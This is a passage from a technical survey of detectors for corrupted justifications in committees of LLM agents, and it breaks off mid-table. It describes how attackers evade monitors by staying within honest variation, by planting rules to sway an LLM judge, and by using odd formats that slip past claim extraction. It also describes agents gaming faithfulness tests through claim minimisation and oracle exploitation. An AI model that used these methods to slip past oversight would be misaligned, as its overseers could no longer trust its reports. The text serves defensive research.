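For formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, the tolerance is 0.15 electronvolts per atom or 25%. When a value fails, the program gives the model the reference value and prompts it to regenerate the claim.

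The researchers tested the lookup on more than 500 prompts with four models. Among answers that gave a molecular formula, the share with a wrong one fell from 22% to 4%. Before correction, the error rate was 0% for well-known compounds and 58% for the most recent ones, so the lookup helped most where the models' knowledge was poor.

Polat and colleagues separate detecting an error from repairing it. Let $e_0$ be the original error rate, $r_d$ the share of errors the verifier detects and $r_p$ the share of detected errors the model then repairs. Ignoring any correct answers that the process spoils, the remaining error rate is:

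$$e_1 = e_0(1 - r_d r_p)$$

For molecular formulas, this gives 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or about 4.5%, close to the observed 4%. Across kinds of claim, the models repaired 80% to 97% of the errors that the verifier flagged. The verifier's detection rate varied much more, from 19% to 94%. Qwen3-235B gave a wrong formation energy in 59% of the answers that stated one, and the verifier detected none of these 57 errors during generation.

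Many failures occurred before the lookup, when the program tried to extract the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote its formulas with special subscript characters that the program could not read. Half of its formulas were wrong, and the verifier caught almost none of the errors. An attacker could exploit this by writing false values in an unusual format. A safer design would report unreadable claims as unchecked instead of letting them pass.

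A program can also flag correct answers because it compares them with the wrong kind of reference value. Polat and colleagues first checked the band gaps that models reported against calculated values from the Materials Project. A band gap is a property that determines how a material conducts electricity. The calculated values are 1 to 2 electronvolts below those measured in experiments, and the models usually reported experimental values. Of the 116 answers flagged as errors, 107 were correct experimental values. The researchers recommend specifying in advance which kinds of reference value count, and accepting any documented kind when the kinds differ.

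These errors were model mistakes rather than attacks, and an attacker could pass the lookup by stating only correct values. Polat and colleagues found that correcting individual values improved the final answer only when the verifier also covered the quantity that the model derived from them. A justification can likewise draw an unsupported conclusion from accurate values, all of which would pass the lookup.

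Polat and colleagues also compared the deterministic verifier with an LLM judge that had no tools and with detectors based on repeated sampling. One of the sampling detectors generates eight answers to the same prompt and flags a claim if the most common value appears in no more than two of them. Each method had a different strength:

- **Deterministic verifier:** It detected the most errors where the program could extract claims reliably. It was also the only method that supplied a correct value, and a reader can trace each of its flags to a database record or a physical law.
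- **LLM judge:** Its flags were precise where claims were hard to extract with fixed rules. But the judge can invent facts in the same way as the model it is judging, and nobody can inspect how it reached its decision.
- **Sampling consistency:** It detected the most errors in formation energies, at 67%, where the deterministic verifier struggled.

When the researchers used sampling consistency to look for formation-energy errors that the verifier had missed, the detection rate rose from 19% to about 95% where the program could extract the values. The answers did not become more accurate, because sampling did not supply a correct value and only 46% of the regenerated answers were right. Sampling also raised many false alarms, and for Claude Sonnet 5 it flagged 94% of the correct formation energies.

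## Learned detectors, from sentence encoders to fine-tuned classifiers

A learned detector uses a neural network trained on examples, whereas word overlap, citation checks and database lookups follow hand-written rules. The network can match sentences that share few words, which the rule-based checks do badly. But it can also miss changes that its training didn't prepare it to detect, and nobody can tell in advance which changes those are.

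### Comparing texts by angle

The detector built into Xu and Ounis's protocol is CRSE, a sentence encoder they made by further training e5-base, a public encoder. CRSE takes an agent's whole submission, with all five fields joined into one text, and outputs a vector of 512 numbers, scaled to length 1 so that only its direction matters.

The further training was contrastive, which means that it pulled the vectors of honest texts together and pushed those of corrupted texts away. It started from 488 Wikipedia passages on science and technology, and GPT-4o wrote the corrupted versions. In the simplest case, with one honest partner and one corrupted text, a contrastive loss looks like this:

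$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + e^{s_-/\tau}}$$

Here $s_+$ is the similarity between a text and its honest partner, $s_-$ is its similarity to the corrupted text, and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how much small differences count. CRSE's training lowered $\tau$ from about 0.20 to about 0.12. At 0.12, the loss is 0.36 when $s_+ = 0.9$ and $s_- = 0.8$. If training lowers $s_-$ to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.007.

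To score an agent, a program finds the geometric median of the other agents' vectors, the point $m$ with the smallest total distance to them. It then measures the angle between that point and the agent's own vector $e$:

$$s = \arccos\left(\frac{e \cdot m}{\lVert m \rVert}\right)$$

A larger angle is more suspicious. A single distant vector moves the geometric median less than it moves an average, so the median is harder to manipulate.

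Xu and Ounis write that an agent can compute this score without knowing who is honest. But their test used the median of only the honest vectors, which a real committee cannot calculate, so the test was slightly easier than real use.

The encoder's main weakness is that it can place a corrupted text closer to an honest one than a harmless paraphrase. Consider three made-up sentences:

- "Ice cover fell in most summers."
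- "In the majority of summers, the ice shrank."
- "Ice cover fell in all summers."

The second sentence paraphrases the first in mostly different words, while the third changes the meaning by changing one word. Encoder training usually rewards similar vectors for paraphrases, so the encoder learns to ignore most differences in wording. To keep the second sentence close to the first and the third far from it, the encoder would have to ignore many changed words but respond strongly to the switch from "most" to "all". The rest of the submission probably makes this harder, because the verdict, the identifiers and the claim can be identical in honest and corrupted versions.

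This invariance to wording, which Xu and Ounis blame for CRSE's poor results, can't fully explain them, because CRSE's training included edits similar to a scope shift. The instructions for corrupting the Wikipedia texts included deleting qualifiers such as "in most cases" and turning correlations into causes. What CRSE learned from these edits did not carry over well to the agents' submissions.

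CRSE had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.9946 on an earlier benchmark. The corrupted texts in that benchmark attacked the verdict, so the encoder could separate them by their stance on the claim. When the corrupted texts kept the honest verdict, that difference disappeared and the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.74. Familiarity with GPT-4o's writing may also have inflated the earlier score, because GPT-4o wrote the corrupted texts for both the training and the benchmark. Xu and Ounis are still checking how many test episodes the 0.9946 figure covers.

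In the pilot with 40 attacks, the angle had a correlation of 0.43 with the harm that the LLM judge assigned (95% interval 0.13 to 0.65). More harmful texts tended to have larger angles, but an honest agent with an unusual style can also produce a large angle.

### Testing each sentence against the evidence

A natural language inference (NLI) classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns three probabilities that add up to 1, for the premise entailing the hypothesis, contradicting it, and doing neither. Xu and Ounis used a ready-made classifier from the DeBERTa-v3 family. It processes both texts together, so it can compare phrases across them directly, whereas a sentence encoder turns each text into a vector separately.

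The premise is all the cited evidence joined together, and each sentence of the justification serves as a hypothesis in turn. The justification's score is the highest contradiction probability of any sentence. For evidence $E$ and sentences $h_1, h_2, \dots$, the score is:

$$s = \max_k P(\text{contradiction} \mid E, h_k)$$

The sea-ice example shows the difficulty. Its evidence consists of a comparison of end-of-summer ice in two decades and a finding that the remaining ice is thinner. The probabilities below are made up, but a good classifier would produce similar ones.

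| Sentence in the justification | Entailed | Neither | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining ice is thinner. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| There was less ice all year round in the 2010s. | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Shipping caused the loss. | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| There was more ice at the end of summer in the 2010s. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

A justification made of the first three sentences would score only 0.05, even though two of them are unsupported. The classifier correctly labels the shipping sentence "neither", because nothing in the evidence rules out a shipping effect, but that label doesn't count toward the score.

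A scope shift contradicts the evidence only if the evidence rules out the altered claim. If the passage had reported a decline *only* at the end of summer, "all year round" would contradict it. Real evidence often describes what someone measured but not what they did not find, so an attacker can often exaggerate without contradicting it.

A detector could instead score each sentence by $1 - P(\text{entailment})$, which would give the shipping sentence 0.98 but would also flag honest sentences that add background knowledge or connect two points. Taking the highest score in the text makes these mistakes matter more, because one wrongly flagged sentence is enough to flag the whole justification. If the classifier wrongly flagged 4% of honest sentences and its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%, of honest justifications with five sentences.

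Joining the passages also hides citation errors. If a sentence credits passage 1 with a finding that appears only in passage 2, the combined premise still entails it. Checking each sentence against the passage it cites would catch this error if the justification links its sentences to passages.

Lawyers face the same problem when a brief cites a case for something the court never said. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) introduces PARCEL, a benchmark built from 85 decisions of New York's highest court. Its 3,396 short claims say what the court held, reasoned or described in a decision, in the style of the explanations lawyers put in brackets after a citation. About a quarter of the claims are labelled as supported by the decision, half as refuted and a quarter as "not found".

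A language model wrote supported claims from each court decision and then altered them. It made refuted claims by reversing outcomes, swapping names, crediting the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge, or changing conditions, for example from "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of". It made not-found claims by adding a precedent the decision never cites, a plausible detail missing from the decision, such as a filing date, or a statement that the court had declined to address an argument that never came up.

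Demir and Canbaz gave seven LLMs the full decision and one claim at a time, without worked examples. The best accuracy was 0.97, but models still labelled some unsupported claims as supported (false entailments). Missing support was harder to detect than contradiction, and the invented but plausible citations reduced performance most.

A model with an overall accuracy of 0.97 can still have a serious weakness on unsupported claims. It would make about 102 errors out of 3,396, and if all of them fell on the roughly 849 not-found claims, it would get 12% of those wrong. PARCEL tests prompted LLMs, not a small trained classifier like DeBERTa, but the distinction between missing support and contradiction affects both.

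### Asking a language model to grade the support

An LLM judge can check directly for missing support. Xu and Ounis used the same gpt-4o judge that had measured harm in the pilot, and subtracted its grounding score from 10 so that a higher value marks a more suspicious justification. Each justification takes one call to the model.

A judge reads sentences in context, so it can follow an argument that an NLI classifier receives only in pieces. But it has to give the whole text a single score. If four sentences are well supported and the fifth widens a time span, the judge may deduct a point or two, and an honest agent might lose as much for a missing citation. Grading each assertion separately would make the error easier to find but would require more calls or a longer output.

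Whole-number scores also make it hard to choose a threshold. If 3% of honest texts had a suspicion score of 6 or more and 9% had a score of 5 or more, no threshold would give a false-positive rate of 5%.

The attacker also writes part of the judge's input. A corrupted justification could include a false rule, such as "background statements count as supported unless a passage denies them". The spam and toxicity experiments described earlier showed that planted rules can change a model's classifications. Xu and Ounis's attackers did not try planting rules to influence the judge.

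A judge can also be given the right evidence and misread it. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, studied LLMs that classify network traffic as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack. Four detection tools report a label for each traffic record, and Zhang corrupted up to three of them so that they gave the same wrong label.

To help the model, Zhang added an independent check that the corrupted tools could not influence. It compares the raw features of a record $x$ with known examples of each traffic type. The trust score for type $y$ is the distance to the nearest example of any other type, divided by the distance to the nearest example of $y$:

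$$T(x,y) = \frac{\min_{y' \neq y} \text{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}_{y'})}{\text{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}_y)}$$

Suppose a record lies 2 units from the nearest known denial-of-service attack, 6 units from the nearest harmless record and further from everything else. The trust score is 6/2 = 3 for denial of service and 2/6 = 0.33 for harmless. A score above 1 favours the type being scored, so the answer "harmless, with a trust score of 0.33" would give a correct number in support of the wrong conclusion.

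Zhang found the models often misread the trust scores. A revised prompt gave the check's result as a category, such as "supports DoS", and required the model to repeat the supported type before giving its verdict. The table shows accuracy with three of the four tools corrupted. "Persistent" means that the same tools stayed corrupted for a whole block of records, and "sporadic" means that the corrupted tools varied from record to record.

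| Model | Corruption | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Persistent | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sporadic | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Persistent | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sporadic | 0.74 | 0.99 |

The nearest-example check had an accuracy of 1.00 in every condition when used alone, so the right answer was always available to the models. Each condition had only 210 records. Zhang tuned the new prompt on separate data, but he designed it after seeing failures on the test data. Both models are small and date from 2024, so newer ones may misread less. The check also depended on clean reference examples, and when Zhang corrupted their labels, the system inherited the errors.

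The practical lesson is to have a judge of justifications label each assertion and cite the passage that supports it before giving an overall grade. None of these studies tested whether this helps with scope shifts.

### Training a classifier on clean and corrupted pairs

A supervised classifier learns from examples labelled as honest or corrupted. It would take the evidence, the verdict and the justification as input, and output a probability $p$ that the justification is corrupted. Training usually minimises a loss of $-\log p$ for each corrupted example and $-\log(1-p)$ for each honest one. For a corrupted example, the loss is 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9 and 2.30 when $p$ is 0.1.

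None of the five detectors that Xu and Ounis compared is a classifier trained on labelled scope shifts or reasoning substitutions. CRSE comes closest, but it was trained on other attacks and outputs a vector. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well such a classifier would do.

The main danger is that the classifier learns to recognise how the corrupted texts were made. If one prompt produces the honest texts and another produces the attacks, the attacks may be slightly longer or use certain phrases more often. A classifier could then score well without using the evidence, and fail when an attacker uses a different model or prompt.

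Minimal pairs reduce this risk. The two justifications in each pair differ only in the error, for example "less ice at the end of summer" and "less ice all year round", so a detector can't rely on length, style or topic. It could still learn to flag "all year round" wherever the phrase appears, so the training data also needs cases where the evidence covers the whole year and the phrase is correct.

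Three tests would help to show what the classifier has learned:

- Remove the evidence from the input. If accuracy barely changes, the classifier is not checking support.
- Test it on corrupted texts from a model that wrote none of the training examples.
- Keep all the texts about one claim in either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier can't recognise the claim.

A related experiment used labels from a program that checks mathematical proofs. In *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026), a language model writes a justification followed by a short claim, and a program supplies the correct label. A small linear classifier then averages the model's internal activations over the justification and predicts that label. The training loss has three parts:

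$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_{\text{claim}} L_{\text{claim}} + \lambda_{\text{cons}} L_{\text{cons}}$$

The first part trains the model to predict the next piece of text, the second trains it to make the correct claim, and the third trains the activations to encode the program's label. The two $\lambda$ values weight the second and third parts.

The proof experiment used GPT-2, an early, small language model, and Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Ananthula and Kumarappan trained on 1,000 examples from six simple theorem templates and tested on 200. They made invalid proofs in seven ways, including using the wrong lemma, renaming a variable and deleting the last line. For example, a proof that $a + b = b + a$ might cite the rule that $a \cdot b = b \cdot a$, and Lean would reject the proof.

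Without the third part of the loss, the small classifier was right about half the time, no better than chance. With it, accuracy reached 100% whether the classifier read the justification, the proof or both. The classifier also changed its answer correctly on every minimal pair. Accuracy was 41% when it was trained with random labels and 52% when it read an irrelevant part of the text.

The perfect score for justifications doesn't show that the classifier understood the proofs. The researchers drew the justifications from small pools of stock sentences, with five for each kind of error and four for each area of mathematics when the proof was valid, so a classifier could get everything right by learning which sentences belonged to which pool. Ananthula and Kumarappan acknowledge that tests that swap text between examples can exploit templates.

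They also paired justifications and proofs that pointed to opposite labels. The classifier that read justifications and the one that read proofs disagreed on every pair, each giving the label that matched the text it read. A classifier that reads only the justification would therefore label a broken proof "valid" if the justification described a valid one, so catching a corrupted justification requires comparing it with the proof.

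Their experiment on computer code produced something close to verdict-preserving corruption without an attacker. The model's activations carried the right label 98.6% of the time and its short claims were correct, but its fluent explanations described unrelated algorithms. A detector that read only the activations would have accepted those explanations. A version built on GPT-2, which had already learned ordinary English, failed in the same way, so weak language skills were not the cause.

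Activations can influence an answer even when the explanation is useless. In a separate experiment with artificial data, replacing the activations for the justification changed the model's claim in 73% to 89% of cases after this training and in 31% without it. Such methods also need access to the model's internals, which a committee would not have if the attacker ran the agent.

### Changing a reason to see whether the decision moves

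A counterfactual test changes something an agent gave as a reason and reruns the task. If the result doesn't change, the reason probably didn't matter. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studies such a test for an LLM agent that designs machine-learning systems and explains its choices. If the agent says income is an important input for predicting credit risk, the program removes income, retrains the system and measures its accuracy again.

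Let $Q$ be the original accuracy and $Q_{\neg i}$ the accuracy after contradicting reason $i$. With $k$ reasons, the score is the average drop, counting any improvement as zero:

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max(0,\, Q - Q_{\neg i})$$

Suppose the original accuracy is 0.80 and the agent gives three reasons. Contradicting each one in turn changes the accuracy to 0.74, 0.79 and 0.81. The drops are 0.06, 0.01 and 0, so the score is their mean, about 0.023. A *low* score is suspicious here, unlike with the other detectors.

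Lee and colleagues describe four ways the test can fail. The first, which they call *silence*, occurs when the program can't extract any reasons or when every drop is too small to distinguish from noise. The test then returns a minimum value that looks like a bad score, although it doesn't measure anything.

A test is *untested* if it has too little influence on the agent for cheating to be worthwhile. To measure this influence, the researchers divide the average contribution of the test to the agent's reward by the standard deviation of the accuracy. With $\lambda_t$ as the weight of the test in round $t$ of $T$:

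$$\rho = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t\, \text{RCS}_t}{\text{sd}(Q_1, \dots, Q_T)}$$

In the original system, this ratio averaged between 0.007 and 0.089 on the six datasets. The agent had almost no incentive to game the test, so its good behaviour was no evidence that the test was robust.

*Claim minimisation* means raising the average by giving fewer reasons. In the example above, deleting the third reason raises the score from 0.023 to 0.035 without changing the system. Lee and colleagues ran a version that groups some reasons together, so deleting one doesn't always raise the score. Their agent shortened its lists when a prompt explained the scoring and asked for fewer reasons. It did not discover this on its own, even when the researchers raised the ratio to between about 42 and 64. They consider this weak evidence of robustness, because the runs were short and the feedback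 did not mention the number of reasons.

With *oracle exploitation*, the agent tries reasons on the test before submitting and keeps those that pass. Lee and colleagues let the agent test up to four inputs per round. On four of the six datasets, the agent then gave fewer reasons and a larger share of them passed, while faithfulness measured on separate data fell. The scoring method may explain part of the fall. The study used one model and three runs per setting, and repeating an identical setting could change the score on separate data by a factor of 0.61 to 2.71.

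The test could also work on fact-checking agents. A program could delete passage 1 or change its dates, then check whether the verdict changes. This might expose a substituted reason that played no part in the decision. However, if passages 1 and 2 were each enough to refute the claim, deleting either one alone would not change the verdict, and a genuine reason would look irrelevant.

A scope shift could easily pass this deletion test. Suppose the verdict depends on passage 1, and the attacker describes its summer measurements as covering the whole year. Deleting the passage changes the verdict, so the citation appears to matter, even though the description is wrong. The test also assumes that the agent behaves the same way when rerun, but a corrupt agent can give whichever verdict makes its stated reason look decisive.

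## How variation among honest agents limits detection

A detector that looks for unusual justifications works only if corruption makes a text differ from honest texts more than honest texts differ from one another. Suppose honest agents take anywhere from 20 to 60 words to describe the same finding. A rule based on length would miss an attacker who adds ten words, though it would catch that attack if every honest agent wrote exactly 30 words.

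Xu and Ounis measured both quantities for their sentence encoder in the pilot with ten claims, using each text's angle from the centre of the other honest texts.

| | Radians | Degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Honest texts, median | 0.528 | 30 |
| Attacks, medians of the four conditions | 0.58 to 0.85 | 33 to 49 |
| Protocol's acceptance radius | 0.65 | 37 |
| Honest texts, 90th percentile | 0.992 | 57 |
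| Honest texts, 95th percentile | 1.126 | 65 |
| Most distant honest text | 1.281 | 73 |

To keep 90% of the honest texts, the radius has to be at least 0.992. That is larger than all four attack medians, so it would accept at least half of the attacks in every condition. Even in the most distant condition, excluding half of the attacks requires a radius below 0.85, which discards more than 10% of the honest texts. Over all 50 claims, keeping 90% of the honest texts requires a radius of 0.94, which has the same problem.

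The separation between attacks and honest texts is the attack median minus the honest 90th percentile. If it is positive, a threshold that flags 10% of honest texts catches more than half of the attacks. In the pilot, it ranged from −0.41 to −0.14.

These figures may overstate the difficulty. The 80 honest texts are everything that eight agents wrote on ten claims, including any text whose verdict differed from the majority's. This encoder separates texts with different verdicts well, but the protocol never compares such texts. The honest texts that the filter has to handle are therefore probably closer together than the table indicates. Xu and Ounis don't report the spread of these texts separately.

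The gpt-4o judge that Xu and Ounis used had a similar problem. On its scale of missing support, the 95th percentile for honest agents was 5, higher than most of the attack medians reported earlier (3 to 5.5).

Because of this overlap, lowering the threshold on the judge's grounding scores reduces false flags but misses more attacks. In a committee of eight honest and two corrupt agents, a threshold of 7 or lower (which covers about 18% of honest justifications and 80% of corrupted ones) would flag an average of 1.6 corrupt agents and 1.4 honest ones per round. A threshold of 4 or lower would flag an average of 0.64 corrupt agents and 0.16 honest ones, so most flags would be correct, but about two-thirds of the attacks would be missed.

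### Whether any filter can work on free text

Xu and Ounis draw a much stronger conclusion from the overlap, and they word it in three ways. In the abstract, they rule out filters based on embeddings (the vectors that an encoder produces). In the list of contributions, they say that no filter "of any kind" can work on free-text justifications. In the conclusion, they rule out geometric, entailment-based and judge-based filters.

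The paper's own comparison of five detectors contradicts the broadest version of the claim. At a threshold that flagged 5% of honest texts, lexical conformity caught 38% to 40% of scope shifts and 68% to 80% of reasoning substitutions, all in free text. If a detector catches more than half of the attacks at that threshold, the typical attack scores beyond the honest 95th percentile. Counting words therefore reversed the inequality for reasoning substitutions, without any change to the agents or their instructions. The typical scope shift still fell within the honest range.

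The version of the claim in their conclusion is also too broad, since the judge caught 10% to 50% of attacks at the same false-positive rate, though with only ten attacks per condition. The claim does fit the only encoder they tested on these attacks, which caught 0% to 8%. Flagging 5% of all texts at random would catch about 5% of attacks.

Corrupted and honest texts can overlap in their distance from the centre but may still be separable by another measurement, because distance ignores direction. If the texts were points on a map, the honest ones might spread 10 km to the east and west of the centre but only 1 km to the north and south. A corrupted text 5 km north of the centre would be closer to it than many honest texts, but a detector that measured only north–south position would find it easily.

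Xu and Ounis prove one narrow impossibility result. If an honest text and a corrupted text have the same verdict and exactly the same vector, no rule that uses only the vectors can tell them apart, though a rule that uses the words still could.

The broad claim could still be true for attackers who reuse the honest agents' words, but the overlap in angles and judge scores doesn't establish it.

### Hiding inside honest variation in distributed learning

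Researchers in distributed learning described this problem years earlier. In distributed learning, many computers called workers each train a copy of a model on part of the data, and a server combines the parameters they send back. A corrupt worker can send anything, so some servers discard outlying values. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can get past this defense with small changes to many parameters.

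For each parameter, the attacker estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values, and every corrupt worker then reports

$$v = \mu + z\sigma$$

The attacker chooses $z$ so that a few honest workers are likely to be even further out. The attacker can make the estimates from the corrupt workers' own data, without seeing any honest submissions. An attacker in an LLM committee could similarly run a few honest agents privately to see how much their justifications vary.

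Baruch and colleagues give an example with 50 workers, 24 of them corrupt. The attacker needs two honest workers beyond $v$ to make $v$ the median, and they calculate $z = 1.75$ from (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96. This is somewhat too high, because only the 26 honest workers can fall beyond $v$, and 4% of 26 is about one worker. Using 24/26 instead gives a $z$ of about 1.4. The attack doesn't depend on the exact value of $z$, and they report that a shift of one standard deviation is sometimes enough to take control of training.

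A rule called Krum keeps only the worker whose parameters are closest to those of its neighbours. If a model has $d$ parameters with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, an honest worker's squared distance from the mean is $d\sigma^2$ on average. An attacker who shifts each parameter by $z$ standard deviations has a squared distance of $dz^2\sigma^2$. With $z = 0.5$, this is a quarter of the honest average, so the corrupt submission looks more typical than most honest ones. It still does damage because the corrupt workers all deviate in the same direction, while honest deviations point in different directions and largely cancel out. With 20% of workers corrupt, the attack reduced the accuracy of an image classifier by 50%. Researchers still use the attack to test new defences, for example in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026).

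Xu and Ounis describe their result as the natural-language version of this attack. The comparison is useful but inexact, because their attacks were slightly further from the center than the median honest text and so didn't look more typical than honest work. Small parameter changes also cause damage over many rounds of training, whereas one false phrase can mislead a reader immediately.

Honest workers vary more when their data differ, as when each hospital trains on its own patients. According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), honest updates can then form several clusters, and a distance-based rule may treat an attack that lies between them as the honest consensus. Similarly, in a committee where half of the honest agents argue from the area of sea ice and half from its thickness, a corrupted text that mentions both could lie closer to the centre than any honest text.

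One remedy reduces the honest variation and leaves the filter alone. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), each worker sends a running average of its updates, known as momentum, instead of the latest update $g_i$:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\, m_i$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, this averages over roughly the last ten updates. The variance of the honest submissions falls to about a tenth, so their standard deviation falls to about a third. A push that the attacker repeats every round doesn't shrink, so one that was one standard deviation out is now about three out and easy to detect.

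When 7 of 15 workers were corrupt, the remedy needed a $\beta$ of 0.999 and more training steps to reach good accuracy in the experiments in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022). *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) shows that it can also fail if the attacker keeps changing which workers it controls.

### Restricting what agents may write

A committee of LLM agents can reduce honest variation by restricting the format of their output. Xu and Ounis tested this on eight Climate-FEVER claims, with eight honest agents and two attackers per claim. They kept the evidence, the language model and the encoder the same and compared three formats:

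- **Free text:** a verdict and up to 120 words of prose.
- **Fixed slots:** a verdict and separate fields for the decisive passage, its relation to the claim, the key quantity, the direction and the scope, with no prose.
- **Short answers:** up to six words in reply to a question generated from the evidence.

The first four rows of the table are angles in radians. The shares of attacks caught are at a 5% false-positive rate.

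| | Free text | Fixed slots | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest median | 0.430 | 0.329 | 0.020 |
| Honest 90th percentile | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.435 |
| Attack median | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.689 |
| Separation | −0.008 | +0.049 | +0.253 |
| Encoder, AUROC | 0.917 | 0.906 | 0.942 |
| Encoder, attacks caught | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| Lexical conformity, AUROC | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.922 |
| Lexical conformity, attacks caught | 81% | 75% | 50% |

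The honest median fell by a factor of about 20 from free text to short answers, while the attack median hardly changed. Xu and Ounis infer that the output format determines whether this kind of agreement protocol is feasible, and advise designers to restrict the format before choosing a detector.

The detection results support this advice only weakly. False alarms depend on the most unusual honest texts, and the honest 90th percentile fell by only about a third. The encoder caught 6 of 16 attacks in free text and 8 of 16 in each of the other formats. Lexical conformity, which relies on counting words, caught 13 in free text, the best result in the experiment, but this fell to 12 and then 8 as the format tightened.

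One possible reason is that changing a single word affects the lexical score more in a short answer. In a six-word answer, one changed word raises the score to 2/7, or 0.29, whether an attacker changed the meaning or an honest agent chose a synonym.

With 16 attacks per format, all of these differences are uncertain. The 95% interval is about 25% to 75% for 8 of 16, and about 54% to 96% for 13 of 16. The 5% threshold is also imprecise, since 5% of 64 honest texts is only about three.

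The attacks were cruder than those in the comparison of five detectors. The attacking model was prompted only to corrupt the reasoning, not to use a scope shift or a reasoning substitution, or to imitate honest agents. This probably helps explain why the encoder detected 38% of attacks in free text here but at most 8% in that comparison.

The honest agents were also new, and their free text varied much less than in the pilot, with a 90th percentile of 0.679 instead of 0.992. This difference of 0.313 is larger than the difference of 0.244 between free text and short answers within this experiment. The choice of agents, prompts and claims may therefore affect honest variation as much as the format does.

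The short answers were so uniform that a program could have checked whether the strings matched, without using an encoder. The median angle was 0.020 radians, or about one degree, and Xu and Ounis acknowledge that most of the honest texts were nearly identical. A six-word answer also contains hardly any justification to corrupt.

Fixed slots keep more of the justification. In the sea-ice example, an honest agent could enter "passage 1", "refutes", "ice area", "down" and "end of summer, 1980s to 2010s". An attacker who wanted to claim a year-round loss would have to enter that in the scope slot, where a program could compare it with the other agents' entries.

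However, the slots leave out information that a reader may need. With a single field for the decisive passage, the agent can't explain that passage 2 adds a separate point about thickness. It also can't say how the evidence leads to the verdict, or mention that a comparison of two decades doesn't show what happened in individual years. A reasoning substitution becomes harder to write mainly because the format no longer includes reasoning.

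Adding a free-text field next to the slots would restore the explanation, but the attacker could then fill in the slots correctly and corrupt the prose. If a program instead generated the prose from the slots with a fixed template, the attacker could not add a new argument to it, but the explanation would be limited to what the slots contain.

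## What deterministic checks add to verifiable proofs

A company that runs a fact-checking committee only for its own use can pick whichever detector catches the most corrupted justifications. The choice is harder if it may later have to prove to an auditor or a court what the committee concluded and which checks it ran. The auditor has no reason to trust the company's log, so the record needs signatures that outsiders can verify. Signatures only work on exact data, which favours deterministic checks over neural ones.

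### Digests and quorum certificates

A digest is a short fingerprint of some data, computed by a hash function. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest, and changing one character of the file produces a very different digest. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same digest, so signing the digest amounts to signing the file.

In Xu and Ounis's protocol, when the texts in the winning group agree closely enough, the agents sign a digest of five items joined together:

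- a label for the type of result
- the summary vector of the accepted texts, after rounding
- the protocol's settings
- the round number
- the verdict

When the texts don't agree closely enough, the digest covers the vote count instead of the vector. The label stops anyone from presenting a signature on the vote count alone as a signature on text agreement.

A quorum certificate needs signatures on the same digest from 2*f* + 1 distinct agents, the number that must also back a verdict. At least $(2f+1) - f = f+1$ of these signers are honest, or three out of five when *f* = 2. A corrupt agent can sign several digests, but a verifier counts each agent only once per certificate.

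An honest agent computes the digest itself and signs only that one digest in the round. This rule matters because two certificates in a committee of ten can have no signers in common, so counting signatures doesn't rule out two valid certificates for different results. The protocol prevents such conflicts by ensuring that all honest agents receive the same submissions and compute the same bytes from them.

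Suppose instead that all ten agents are in the accepted core and the eight honest ones split evenly between two slightly different digests. If the two corrupt agents sign both, each digest has six signatures and the committee certifies two results for the same round. In a core of exactly five, a single mismatch leaves four signatures, which is too few for a certificate.

Xu and Ounis tested this logic with a program that simulates signatures, so they did not measure the overhead of real cryptography. The result files from their earlier version left out the digests, so outsiders could not check the claim that 74% of static rounds and 72% of rushing rounds had produced a digest of the texts. The software now saves this record for each round.

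### How a neural score breaks the digest

Neural networks usually compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Because the computer rounds after each step, the result can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same text.

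Xu and Ounis reran their sentence encoder on the texts from their 50 main tasks and compared the new vectors with the stored ones. The largest difference in any coordinate was 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is far too small to affect detection, but any difference changes the digest. The preprint describes the test in one place as using a second computing environment and in others as using a single machine, so it is unclear how much the vectors would differ between independent agents' computers.

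Rounding numbers before hashing them does not guarantee that nearly equal values produce the same digest. If two agents compute 0.4999999 and 0.5000001 and round to the nearest whole number, one gets 0 and the other gets 1, so their digests differ even though their values were only 2 × 10⁻⁷ apart.

Coarser rounding leaves fewer boundaries where this can happen. If two machines' values differ by $\delta$ and the rounding step is $\eta$, a boundary falls between them with probability $\delta/\eta$, assuming the values are equally likely to fall anywhere between boundaries. For a vector of $d$ numbers with independent positions, the chance that all of them round the same way is

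$$P = \left(1 - \frac{\delta}{\eta}\right)^d$$

The encoder's vectors have 512 numbers, and the protocol uses a step of 10⁻⁶. The table applies the formula to two values of $\delta$: 10⁻⁸, the average difference Xu and Ounis assume, and 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, the largest they measured.

| Rounding step | Agreement if δ = 10⁻⁸ | Agreement if δ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | Largest shift from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
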